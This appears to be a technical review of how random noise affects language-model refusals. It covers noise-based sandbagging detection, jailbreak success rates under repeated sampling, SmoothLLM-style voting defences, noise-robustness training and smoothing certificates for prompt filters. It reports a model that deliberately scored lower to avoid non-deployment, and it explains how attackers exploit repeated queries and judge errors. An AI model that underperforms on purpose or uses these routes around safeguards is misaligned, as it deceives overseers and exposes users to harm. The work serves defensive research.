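A third explanation is that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and adds a weaker tendency not to use them. This would explain why harmful replies often increase under moderate noise, then decrease as the noise grows.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is a close parallel. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the weights of several models and compared each model's best noisy score with its score without noise. The best noisy score was 1.00 to 1.14 times the original for models trying to do well, and 1.18 to 10.3 times for sandbagging models.

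The largest increases need some caution. Most of the sandbagging models were prompted to give wrong answers. The model whose score rose tenfold must have started below 10% on a science test where most questions had four options. Noise could raise such a score to about 25% just by making the model guess.

The researchers gave Mistral Large 30 grade-school maths problems, along with a note implying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It solved 20 without noise. Two noisy versions each solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentives in the note. Guessing cannot explain this improvement, because the problems required written answers. The noise seems to have stopped the model from acting on the note without damaging its arithmetic.

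Suppression that is trained into a model is a closer match to refusal. Developers had trained two of the models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Noise raised their scores threefold and fivefold when the password was missing, but produced almost no improvement when it was present. Training can therefore produce suppression that fails under noise before the hidden skill does.

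This does not mean every trained suppression is weak. Tice and colleagues point out that their method works only if noise disrupts the sandbagging more than it disrupts the skill being tested, and that harder skills may be more fragile. For the same reason, a model may fail at a harmful task that needs long, exact work, even after noise has removed its refusal.

The measurements by Guo and colleagues also suggest that safety training can make refusals more tolerant of small random changes to the weights. The researchers measured how sensitive a refusal's probability was to changes in different weight directions. If these sensitivities are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, random noise with variance σ² in each weight lowers the log-probability of the refusal by an average of roughly

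½σ² · (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Safety training reduced the largest sensitivity by about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science task. Fine-tuning can follow the most sensitive directions, while random noise spreads over all directions and mostly misses the sensitive ones. This may be why Kaya found almost no average loss of safety from small random weight changes, even though a little ordinary training can remove most refusals.

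The approximation holds only for small noise, so we can infer little from it about the larger changes that Tice and colleagues used. They also kept the best score from five random draws, each tested at about 100 noise strengths, which favours rare improvements over typical ones. But the improvements were not very rare, since 61% to 100% of individual draws on sandbagging models, depending on the model and with each draw at its best noise strength, beat the largest improvement seen in the matching model that was trying to do well.

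## Who chooses among the noisy replies

How likely a single noisy reply is to be harmful depends on whether the noise breaks the attack or the refusal first. But attackers and defenders both collect many replies to the same prompt. An attacker can discard every refusal and use the one answer that helps, while a defender who takes a vote shows the user one reply from the majority.

### One formula, two thresholds

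Vega and colleagues and Robey and colleagues both count an attack as successful when the harmful share of N noisy replies to one prompt exceeds a threshold. They differ only in that threshold. With 25 draws, Vega and colleagues required one to three harmful replies. SmoothLLM, the defense by Robey and colleagues, takes a vote, which with ten copies fails only if at least six replies are harmful.

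Let p be the chance that one draw gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. If the draws are independent, the chance of exactly x harmful replies out of N follows the binomial formula

P(x) = C(N, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˣ

where C(N, x) is the number of ways to pick x replies out of N. With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, for ten draws and 0.93 for 25. The chance that a vote of ten goes the wrong way is about 0.00015. The model and the noise are identical in all three cases.

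| Rule for a harmful outcome | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 25 | 22% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 25 | 0.2% | 46% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| At least 1 of 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| At least 6 of 10 | under 0.001% | 0.015% | 4.7% | 85% |
| All 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 2.8% |

### Voting amplifies the majority

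A vote makes the more common kind of reply even more common. At p = 0.7, a single noisy reply is harmful 70% of the time, but a vote of ten returns a harmful reply about 85% of the time, and a vote of 20 does so 95% of the time. The extra copies remove the occasional refusal that noise would have produced. At p = 0.3, they help the defender by reducing the harmful share from 30% for one draw to 4.7% for ten and 1.7% for 20.

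Noise combined with a vote therefore protects against an attack only if the noise brings p below about one half. On a plain harmful request, the noise does little damage to safety unless it pushes p close to one half or above. Without a vote, any increase in p makes the model less safe.

A vote also makes an attacker's search harder, because the prompt must still work in most of its noisy copies. A prompt that works once in a hundred tries is useful against an undefended model but nearly useless against a vote. A fluent role play, however, may already work in most copies.

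When p is close to one half, a small vote often picks the wrong side. At p = 0.4, most noisy replies are safe, but a vote of ten still returns a harmful one 17% of the time. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) let the system abstain. The system makes copies of the user's message, hides a random part of each, counts the votes, and computes a lower confidence bound on the true share of the leading side. It abstains unless that bound is above one half.

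At their usual confidence level of 99.9%, all ten copies would have to agree, because the bound for ten out of ten is 0.001^(1/10), or 0.501. With 100 copies, 66 would have to agree. So ten copies are enough to make a vote useful on average, but they give weak evidence about any one prompt.

### Asking the voted system again

A user who can query a voted system repeatedly gets back some of the attacker's choice. Each query draws fresh noise and holds a new vote. If one vote returns a harmful reply with probability v, the chance of at least one harmful reply in m queries is

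1 − (1 − v)ᵐ

At p = 0.1, someone who sees every noisy reply needs seven draws for a better than even chance of a harmful one. Someone who sees only the results of ten-copy votes needs about 4,700 queries for the same chance. The figures fall to two draws and 15 queries at p = 0.3, and to two draws and four queries at p = 0.4. The vote is a serious obstacle when p is small, but it becomes a minor one as p approaches one half.

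The operator could derive the noise from the prompt, so that an identical query always gets an identical reply. The attacker would then have to change the prompt slightly each time to get new noise. That is easy, but thousands of nearly identical harmful requests are easier to notice than seven. The protection at low p therefore depends partly on whether the operator limits or monitors repeated queries.

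### Why an average p misleads

For a single prompt, the assumption of independent draws is reasonable because SmoothLLM draws the noise for each copy separately, so one copy's errors don't affect another's. The assumption fails when the binomial formula uses an average p for many prompts, because p differs greatly between prompts.

Suppose 100 requests all have p = 0.1. A vote among ten replies would almost never return a harmful one, and an attacker with 25 tries per request would succeed on about 93 requests. Now suppose 90 of the requests have p = 0.01 and the other ten have p = 0.91. The average is still 0.1, but the vote now returns harmful replies to about ten requests, and the attacker succeeds on only about 30.

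Real requests differ from one another in this way. Most of the harmful requests Larsen tested got the same label under all 20 sampling settings, which suggests that p was close to 0 or 1 for them. Korznikov and colleagues added noise inside Llama 3.1 8B and measured average rates that differed more than a hundredfold between categories of harm.

The results for GPT-4o show the same pattern over more tries. Hughes and colleagues got harmful replies to half of their requests within 100 tries each. If every request had the same p, 1,000 tries would have drawn harmful replies to 99.9% of them, but even 10,000 tries did so for only 89%. The remaining requests must have had a far lower p than those that drew harmful replies early.

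This unevenness may also explain why SmoothLLM raised compliance with plain requests to 8.0% when Mia and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. With ten copies and the same p for every request, p would have to be about one third to produce that rate. More likely, noise pushed p above one half for a few borderline requests, and the vote then made a harmful reply to them nearly certain.

### When the judge is wrong

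These calculations all assume that the judge labels every reply correctly. SmoothLLM's vote relies on a judge, so a labelling error can change which reply the user receives as well as the score researchers report.

Robey and colleagues used a key-phrase judge that counted replies about "unrelated words and symbols" as jailbreaks. As a result, with four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave GCG a higher success rate than changing fewer. They concluded that the noise should stay weak enough for the prompt to keep its meaning.

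The binomial formula may explain why the problem appeared with few copies. If 30% of noisy copies drew a confused reply and none drew a harmful one, the judge would report a jailbreak in 9% of votes with two copies but only 4.7% with ten.

The same error can let a harmful reply through. Suppose ten copies produce one harmful answer, five confused replies and four refusals. A correct judge would label nine replies safe, and the user would get one of those. The key-phrase judge labels the confused replies harmful too, which gives six harmful replies and four safe ones. The software then picks at random from the six, so the user has a one in six chance of getting the harmful answer.

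Harmful replies that the judge misses are a larger problem for a defence that otherwise works well. If p = 0.1 and the judge misses one harmful reply in ten, 90% of the noisy replies are safe and another 1% are harmful but labelled safe. When the vote comes out safe, the software picks from all the replies labelled safe, so the user gets a harmful reply about 1.1% of the time, around 75 times the 0.015% that the binomial formula gives for a perfect judge. Adding copies does not help, because the software still returns one of the replies labelled safe.

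Researchers will not see this failure if they score the defence with its own internal judge, because that judge will pass the same reply again. SmoothLLM's mathematical analysis does not account for the failure either, because it treats the label of the returned reply as equal to the result of the vote.

Judges miss this many replies in practice. For PAIR, Robey and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe text. Hase and colleagues later tested a newer version, Llama Guard 3, on published attacks on Vicuna. It missed 14 of 69 successful PAIR attacks and flagged 9 of 13 failed ones. At a miss rate of one in five, the example above would produce a harmful reply about 2.2% of the time.

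False alarms mainly inflate the measured success of attacks based on many tries. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 100, and a single harmful label among 25 replies counts as a success, then attacks will be recorded as successful for 22% of prompts that never drew a harmful reply. A majority vote would almost never produce this error, but missed harmful replies can make voting defences look safer than they are.

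The binomial formula does not describe RESTA's token-by-token vote well, because every copy receives the winning token and the copies influence one another from then on. A token also needs only more votes than any other to win. If four copies pick the first word of a refusal and the other six split evenly between two ways of agreeing, the refusal wins with 40% of the vote.

### Letting one refusal decide

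Instead of taking a majority vote, a defender can block a prompt if any of its noisy runs produces a refusal, as the detector in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* does. This reverses the attacker's rule. With ten independent draws, an attack with p = 0.7 would get through only if all ten complied, which happens 2.8% of the time, compared with 85% under a majority vote.

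If none of the noisy replies is a refusal, the model answers the original prompt. The noisy replies never reach the user and can only block a request, so this design cannot make a plain harmful request more likely to succeed. SmoothLLM's standard version lacks this guarantee because it returns a reply to an altered copy of the prompt.

The published results favour this rule over voting. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 69% without a defence, 55% with SmoothLLM and 0% with the detector. For AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that collects strategies that have worked, the rates were 75%, 52% and 26%. The detector blocked at most 2% of ordinary harmless prompts.

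Some of this advantage comes from the noise itself. The detector first pushes a token's embedding towards a few points that triggered refusals in earlier trials, and it tries random noise only if that fails. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the blocking rule from the effect of the search.

The rule could also block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a poison works. If each noisy run has a 2% chance of refusing such a request, 50 independent runs would block it 64% of the time. The false-alarm tests used general instructions, which the model rarely comes close to refusing, so they provide little evidence about these requests.

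### Noise without a vote

Smoothing combines noise with a rule for aggregating the results. The studies that found harmful effects from activation noise used only the noise. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over single draws. Gu and colleagues' highest rates counted every request for which noise in at least one layer produced a harmful reply, which is the rule an attacker would use. Neither study measured the result of a majority vote over the noisy runs.

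Their results are good evidence about how a model behaves in a single run with damaged or altered activations, as is usual when an operator steers a model or computes it less exactly. They are much weaker evidence against a defence that runs the model several times and takes a vote.

We can predict almost nothing about the effect of a vote from the average rates. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6% of noisy runs. If every request had a 4.6% chance of a harmful reply, a vote of ten would return one about twice in a million cases. If about 6% of requests had a 75% chance and the rest had none, the average would be the same, but the vote would return harmful replies to 5.7% of requests, compared with 4.6% for a single draw.

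Much of this could be worked out from Korznikov and colleagues' 100,000 replies per model, without new runs. Each request has 1,000 noisy replies, and the harmful share among them is a good estimate of its p. Averaging the binomial result over the 100 requests would give the harmful rate under a vote. They reported such a share for one request, where strong noise made Llama comply in 18% of runs. A vote of ten would reduce that to about 0.4%. However, their judge counts nonsense as safe, so at that noise strength the reply chosen by the vote could be useless.

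A full experiment would need plain harmful requests, attacked prompts and harmless prompts, including some on sensitive subjects. For each prompt and noise strength, it would have to estimate p from many draws and label refusals, harmful answers and broken replies separately. It would then compare the voted reply with a single noisy reply and the model's reply without noise, using a second judge that plays no part in the vote. It should also test repeated queries and report how much usefulness the voted replies lose.

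No published study appears to have done this with random noise in the hidden states. RESTA comes close, but it adds noise to the embeddings, and its tests covered attacked and harmless prompts but not plain harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues take a vote over changes inside the model, but they block attention to random tokens instead of adding noise, and they first train the model to cope with the missing text.

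*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* gives one reason to expect limited protection from such a vote. Noise in the hidden states had to be very strong to have an effect, seldom made a model refuse a jailbreak, and worked less often in deeper layers. If p stays above one half for most attacked prompts, a vote would make those attacks more reliable. The vote could still undo much of the damage that the same noise does to plain requests, as long as few of them have a p near or above one half.

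## Can training make refusals withstand noise?

A vote depends on the replies the noisy model gives, and training might improve those replies by making noise less likely to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. If a model's safety training included few noisy examples, its failures under noise may come from that gap rather than from a weakness common to all refusals.

A lower harmful rate after training on noise is not enough to settle this. Such training usually adds new safety examples too, and these can make a model more cautious whether or not there is noise. With h(s) as the harmful rate at noise strength s, a better measure is the rise that noise causes:

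D = h(s) − h(0)

Training that teaches a model to withstand noise should shrink D, and it should do so without making the model refuse harmless requests.

### Training on noisy images

The most complete attempt comes from Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*. They studied models that take both images and text. A network called the vision encoder processes the image, and a connecting module passes the result to a language model. They mainly tested InternVL2 8B, LLaVA-v1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 13B.

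The researchers paired images with 1,200 text prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a test set for measuring how readily a model writes toxic text. They added Gaussian noise to the images, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the brightness range. Classifiers scored each reply for toxicity, threats and similar content, and any score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

This is only indirect evidence about refusals. A polite, detailed answer to a dangerous request could pass the test, and the models produced toxic text in 35% to 58% of cases even with clean images. The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* reports the same effect in four newer models. At the strongest noise level, the rate of toxic text rose by 3.1 percentage points on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and by 12.1 on Ivy-VLM 3B.

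The training had five steps.

1. The researchers collected 4,467 general instructions, such as questions about photographs and charts, to preserve the models' usefulness. GPT-4V expanded answers that were too short.
2. They added 1,000 safety examples from VLGuard, an earlier collection, in which the image relates to the harmful request.
3. They added 1,000 safety examples written for text-only models. Half of these got a random, unrelated photograph, and half had no image.
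4. During training, the software added Gaussian noise to an image with 70% probability. It picked the standard deviation at random between 0.01 and 0.15, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.
5. The researchers fine-tuned the vision encoder for three passes through the data, which took about three hours on one graphics processor.

For comparison, they tuned models on VLGuard with its original recipe, which does not appear to include noise. The table shows the share of toxic replies.

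| Model | Training added | Clean image | Noisy image | Rise with noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | None | 50.5% | 57.2% | 6.7 |
| InternVL2 8B | VLGuard | 27.7% | 39.9% | 12.2 |
| InternVL2 8B | New data with noise | 29.9% | 34.5% | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | None | 57.7% | 60.1% | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | VLGuard | 50.3% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | New data with noise | 43.6% | 42.3% | −1.3 |
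| MiniGPT-4 13B | None | 34.8% | 44.1% | 9.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | VLGuard | 41.3% | 43.7% | 2.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | New data with noise | 16.0% | 16.5% | 0.5 |

Most of the improvement on noisy images also appeared on clean ones. On InternVL2, the new training lowered the rate by 22.7 points on noisy images and 20.6 points on clean ones, so only about two points of the improvement were specific to noise. The same calculation gives about four points for LLaVA and nine for MiniGPT-4. Differences of a point or two may be chance, since MiniGPT-4's rate on clean images had an uncertainty of 1.6 points.

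The InternVL2 results are the best evidence that training with noise helped. The model's two tuned versions were about equally safe on clean images, but noise raised the toxic rate by 12.2 points in the version trained on VLGuard and by only 4.6 points in the version trained with noise. However, the two training sets also differed in content, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the new data without noise, so it can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the data.

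The training made the models only slightly less useful. On MM-Vet, a test of skills such as reading text in images, InternVL2's score with clean images fell from 59.9% to 56.2% and LLaVA's from 33.0% to 30.3%, while MiniGPT-4's barely changed. VLGuard tuning lowered InternVL2's score more, to 42.9%.

On InternVL2 and LLaVA, the researchers changed only the vision encoder, so the language model that writes the reply kept its original weights. On MiniGPT-4, they also tuned the connecting module. The encoder may have learned to produce nearly the same output for a noisy image as for a clean one. That would be useful, but it would not help a refusal withstand noise added inside the language model.

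### Turning an adversarial image into a noisy one

Training on random noise gave little protection against image changes that an attacker chose using gradients. The attack changed each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. After the training, it succeeded on 70.6% of prompts with InternVL2, up from 65.0%. Its success rate fell only slightly on the other two models, from 66.0% to 62.5% on LLaVA and from 59.4% to 53.7% on MiniGPT-4.

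Wang and colleagues therefore added a step that makes the attacker's changes resemble the noise from training. They used DiffPure, an existing method built on a diffusion model, which is a kind of image generator that works by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure first adds a little Gaussian noise to the attacked image, and the diffusion model then removes noise for the same number of steps. With few steps, some noise remains. The tuned vision-language model then receives this partly cleaned image. They call the whole system DiffPure-VLM.

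They checked the remaining noise with a statistic called kurtosis, which describes the shape of a distribution:

Kurt[X] = E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴]

Here X is the change to a pixel, μ is the mean change and σ is the standard deviation. Gaussian noise has a kurtosis of 3. The attacker's changes had a kurtosis of about 1.6, which would be consistent with many pixels having moved close to the allowed limit. After 50 steps of DiffPure, the kurtosis was between 2.9 and 3.2, and the standard deviation was about 0.05, well within the training range.

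| Model | Original model, attacked | Original model, purified | Tuned model, attacked | Tuned model, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | 65.0% | 53.1% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 66.0% | 58.5% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 59.4% | 45.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

The rates for purified images are close to those for ordinary noisy images, with or without tuning. This supports the claim that DiffPure turns an attack into something like random noise. Purification mainly removes the attacker's advantage, and tuning makes the model safer on the noise that remains.

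A text defence could benefit from the same division of work. If training halved the damage that SmoothLLM does to plain requests on Llama 3.1 8B and left its effect on attacks unchanged, SmoothLLM would reduce harm once the share of attacks passed about 16%, instead of about 28%. Text has no direct counterpart to DiffPure, though, because letters cannot change by small amounts. The nearest equivalents are defences in which a model rewrites the prompt or fills in hidden words.

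The image results come from attackers who did not plan for purification. An attacker who knew about it could search for changes that survive it, and Wang and colleagues describe no such test. Stronger attacks also required more purification steps. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 64 levels, 50 steps did not return InternVL2 or MiniGPT-4 to the clean rate, and the researchers recommend 100 as a compromise.

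### A learned reaction to gibberish

Training can also teach a model to refuse in response to the noise rather than the harm in a request. One version of the chat model Zephyr had been trained to refuse harmful requests followed by 20-token adversarial suffixes. Vega and colleagues tested it with random suffixes of different lengths. The protection held for longer suffixes but faded for shorter ones. The model also refused harmless requests more often when they carried a random suffix.

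Two rules would fit the training examples equally well, since both lead the model to refuse a harmful request with a 20-token suffix. The model could refuse because the request is harmful and ignore the string after it, or it could refuse because a long, meaningless string is present. Only under the second rule would we expect protection to depend on the string's length and responses to harmless requests to get worse too. The tests found both effects.

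Vega and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but was not the reason for it. The results for other kinds of noise fit this explanation. The training protected least against randomly deleted characters, which add no strange string for the model to detect.

The model may still have learned something about harm, since it can follow both rules at once. The test is also an imperfect guide to training on random noise, because the developers used suffixes found by search. But it shows that success on the kind of noise used in training can be a poor predictor of success on other kinds.

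A model with this habit would work badly with SmoothLLM, which adds typing errors that can make an ordinary question look like gibberish. If the model refused most of the altered copies, the vote would almost certainly lead to a refusal, even though the question was harmless.

Adding the same noise to harmless training examples, and training the model to answer them normally, can make the shortcut useless. Wang and colleagues added noise to the images in both their general instruction data and their safety examples, so noise was almost no guide to whether the model should refuse. Their tuned models stayed useful on noisy images, with MM-Vet scores of 52.5% for InternVL2, 29.8% for LLaVA and 27.3% for MiniGPT-4, all within four points of their scores on clean images.

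### Training with noise in the hidden states

Neither of these experiments trained a language model to cope with noise in its own hidden states. Gu and colleagues did, after developing a probe to measure how strongly noise affects a refusal. The probe takes the reply y that the model gave to prompt x without noise and computes its negative log-likelihood:

L(x, y) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

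where π is the probability the model gives to each token of that reply. The researchers compute L with and without noise in the hidden states. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. Its score is about 1.05. If noise lowers each probability to 0.5, the score rises to about 6.93, so the model has become much less likely to repeat that refusal.

The probe needs no example of a harmful answer, so it is easy to apply to many requests and models. However, its score also rises if the noisy model would refuse in different words or write nonsense. The score measures how easily noise moves the model away from a particular reply, so a judge still has to decide whether the new reply is harmful.

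Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which random noise in one layer had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. They used 60% of the cases for training with a method called Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT) and kept the rest for testing. For each training request, LAPT adds new random noise to the layer where noise had caused the unsafe reply, then adjusts the weights to make the original safe reply more likely under that noise. Despite its name, LAPT does not search for the most damaging noise.

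The training lasted only 20 steps. The researchers then mixed the trained weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions so that accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, stayed within five percentage points of the original model's. The table shows the results for the three safety-trained models, with the harmful rate measured at whichever layer was most vulnerable.

| Model | Most vulnerable layer, before | Most vulnerable layer, after | Harmful rate there, before | Harmful rate there, after |
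|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 7 | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 19 | 36% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 14 | 35% | 30% |

The most vulnerable layer moved in all three models, and in the three versions without safety training that Gu and colleagues also tested. Training also reduced the weakness. The "after" rates are the highest at any layer, so noise in the new worst layer did less damage than noise in the old one.

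The peak may have moved partly by chance. On Llama 3.1 8B before training, noise had the same 35% success rate at the listed peak and at the comparison layers on either side. When several layers are about equally vulnerable, a small change can determine which one is listed as the peak.

Chance could also explain the five-point improvement on Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers repeated their original attack on that model with three random seeds, the rate at the worst layer ranged from 42% to 65%. In a separate check, their judge's labels matched human labels on only 79% of replies. The larger gains on the other two models are more convincing.

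Llama 3.1 8B may have improved least because it received the weakest treatment. Its mixing weight was 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the other two models, and the results suggest that this number is the share given to the trained weights. If so, the limit on lost accuracy kept the training from having much effect.

On requests outside the training set, training helped Qwen2.5 7B more than the two Llama models. On 420 further requests from AdvBench, the harmful rate fell from 7.4% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 21.4% to 18.3% on Llama 3.2 3B and from 45.5% to 44.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the rate fell from 62.8% to 15.7% on Qwen and by less than four points on each Llama model. These tests presumably included noise, because Llama 3.1 8B refuses nearly all AdvBench requests without it.

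Accuracy on grade-school maths fell by one to four points on the three models, so they do not refuse everything. But a maths test would not show whether they had started refusing harmless questions about medicines or computer security.

Random noise is also easier to withstand than a direction chosen with gradients. Before LAPT, a gradient-based version of the attack reached harmful rates of 74% on Qwen2.5 7B and 82% on Llama 3.1 8B at each model's worst layer, while random noise stayed below 50% on both. LAPT used random directions in training, so its success against them is weak evidence that it protects against chosen ones. Wang and colleagues' tuned models had the same limitation until the purification step removed most of what the attacker had chosen.

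These results seem to conflict with Shahani and colleagues' finding that deeper safety tuning gave no extra protection against activation noise. Their abstract does not mention noise in that tuning. If the tuning did not include noise, the findings are compatible, because further training to refuse under normal conditions need not teach a model to refuse when its hidden states are disturbed. Similarly, after VLGuard tuning, InternVL2 gave far fewer toxic replies to clean images, but toxic replies rose more when noise was added. If the deeper tuning did include noise, its result would be direct evidence against LAPT.

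### What a fair test would need

A fair test would train two versions of the same starting model on the same safety examples for the same number of steps, with noise in only one version. Comparing D between the two would separate the effect of noise from the effect of extra safety training. The noise would also have to appear on harmless training examples, so that the model could not treat it as a sign of harm.

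Tests should include kinds of noise that were absent from training. For example, a model trained on inserted strings could be tested on deleted characters, and a model trained with noise in one layer could be tested with noise in the embeddings or in several layers at once. Cheng and colleagues' noise-augmented alignment, which prepares a model for missing text, would need testing on misspelt text.

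Tests should also use stronger noise than training did. Wang and colleagues trained with standard deviations up to 0.15 and tested the tuned models at about 0.1. They had already tested the four newer, untuned models at about 0.20 and 0.27. Testing the tuned models at those levels would show how quickly the protection fades.

Researchers would have to test every kind and strength of noise on both harmful and harmless requests. A model that can still detect harmful requests despite the noise would refuse them and answer the harmless ones about as often as before. If refusals rose equally for both, the training would have taught the model to refuse requests whenever noise is present, whether or not they are harmful.

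## What smoothing certificates prove for classifiers and prompt filters

Tests of a defence cover only the attacks that researchers tried, while a certificate also covers changes that nobody has thought of yet. Randomized smoothing, the best-known way to obtain a certificate for a classifier, also relies on noisy copies and a vote. A prompt filter is a classifier that labels a prompt "harmful" or "safe" before the chat model reads it.

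### The majority answer under Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard theorem, which they applied to images. It starts with any classifier f and an input x, which is a long list of numbers. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number and returns the label that f gives most often across all possible draws. With two labels, let p be the share of draws that get the majority label. Then g returns the same label for every input closer to x than

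R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64. For scale, a change of length 1.0 could take one pixel of an image from black to white, or shift a thousand pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels.

The proof works because the noise is large compared with the attacker's change to the input. The distribution of noisy copies of x therefore mostly overlaps with the distribution for the changed input. Since f receives only a noisy copy, which often could have come from either input, a small change to the input can change only a limited share of the votes.

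Cohen and colleagues calculated that share for the worst possible classifier, whose errors all lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. After a change of length δ, the original label still gets at least this share of the votes:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the guaranteed share from 90% to about 75%. A change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. No larger radius can be proved from p and σ alone, because some classifier with the same p has a majority that flips just beyond R.

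### Estimating p from samples

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. They set the confidence at 99.9%, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the majority label, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. The radius shrinks much more with few copies, because the bound is only 0.001^(1/n) even if all n copies agree. At σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to almost zero for ten copies, about 0.75 for 100, and about 1.9 for 100,000.

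### A stable answer can be wrong

The theorem assumes nothing about f, including its accuracy. It proves that the majority answer stays the same within the radius, but not that the answer is right. Suppose noise hides the harm in a prompt, so that a filter labels 90% of the prompt's noisy copies "safe". With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is again 0.64, and the certificate guarantees that every input within that distance also passes as safe.

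Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that get the right label and a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% of images had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. Raising σ to 1.0 allowed a radius of 3.0, but only on 12% of images, and overall accuracy dropped to 44%. These classifiers were trained on noisy images because a classifier trained only on clean ones may mislabel most noisy copies.

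Measuring certified accuracy requires the correct labels, which are known for a test set but not for a live prompt. A certificate computed around the plain request behind an attack could prove that small changes will not get that request past the filter, but the operator receives only the attacked prompt. If the attack succeeds, a certificate computed around that prompt would prove only that small changes to it also get past the filter.

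Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to verify correctness directly, without noise. They trained three filters to detect toxic text, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For each filter, they collected the final hidden states of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, in as many dimensions as the hidden state has. They then asked whether the filter would label every point in the box harmful. The last step of each filter is a weighted sum, so the lowest score in the box is simply

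z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ are the weights, lᵢ and uᵢ are the sides of the box, and b is a constant. Every box they tried, including sets of smaller ones, contained points that the filter would label safe.

Kezins and colleagues call these points safety holes, which is probably too strong a term. No one can turn such a point back into a prompt, and perhaps no prompt produces it. The boxes also contain harmless text. The figures for GPT-2 imply that at least 44 of 100 held-out harmless texts fell inside its single box, and a good filter should label those points safe. The result is better evidence of how hard it is to define "all harmful prompts" mathematically than of how often these filters fail.

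### Counting changes in tokens

Gaussian noise suits images because pixels can change by small amounts. Certificates for text usually measure changes by Hamming distance, the number of token positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. A suffix makes the prompt longer, so the calculation first pads the original to a fixed length with blank tokens. Adding 20 tokens then counts as replacing 20 blanks.

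Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved a bound for pixels that also works for tokens. In their method, each copy keeps h of the d tokens, chosen at random, and blanks out the rest. The classifier labels many such copies, and the majority label wins. If an attacker changes r tokens, the share of copies that get any particular label can move by at most

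Δ = 1 − C(d − r, h)/C(d, h)

where C(d, h) again counts the ways to choose h from d. The second term is the chance that a copy keeps none of the changed tokens. Such a copy is identical to one made from the original prompt, so the classifier must give it the same label. The attacker can influence only the remaining copies, and Δ is their share.

The majority label cannot change if p − Δ is greater than 0.5. The table shows what this requires for a 40-token prompt when each copy keeps four tokens.

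| Tokens changed | Largest shift in p | Share of votes needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | over 60% |
| 3 | 0.28 | over 78% |
| 6 | 0.49 | over 99.2% |
| 7 | 0.55 | impossible |
| 20 | 0.95 | impossible |

A GCG suffix is often about 20 tokens long. No certificate covers a suffix of that length here, however confident the filter is, because 95% of the copies contain at least one token the attacker chose. The attack may still fail, but the proof cannot rule out that it succeeds.

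Keeping fewer tokens strengthens the bound but makes classification harder. With one token per copy, the method could in principle certify 19 changes, but a single token rarely shows what a prompt is for. With 20 tokens per copy, changing one token can shift p by up to 0.5, so the method cannot certify even one change.

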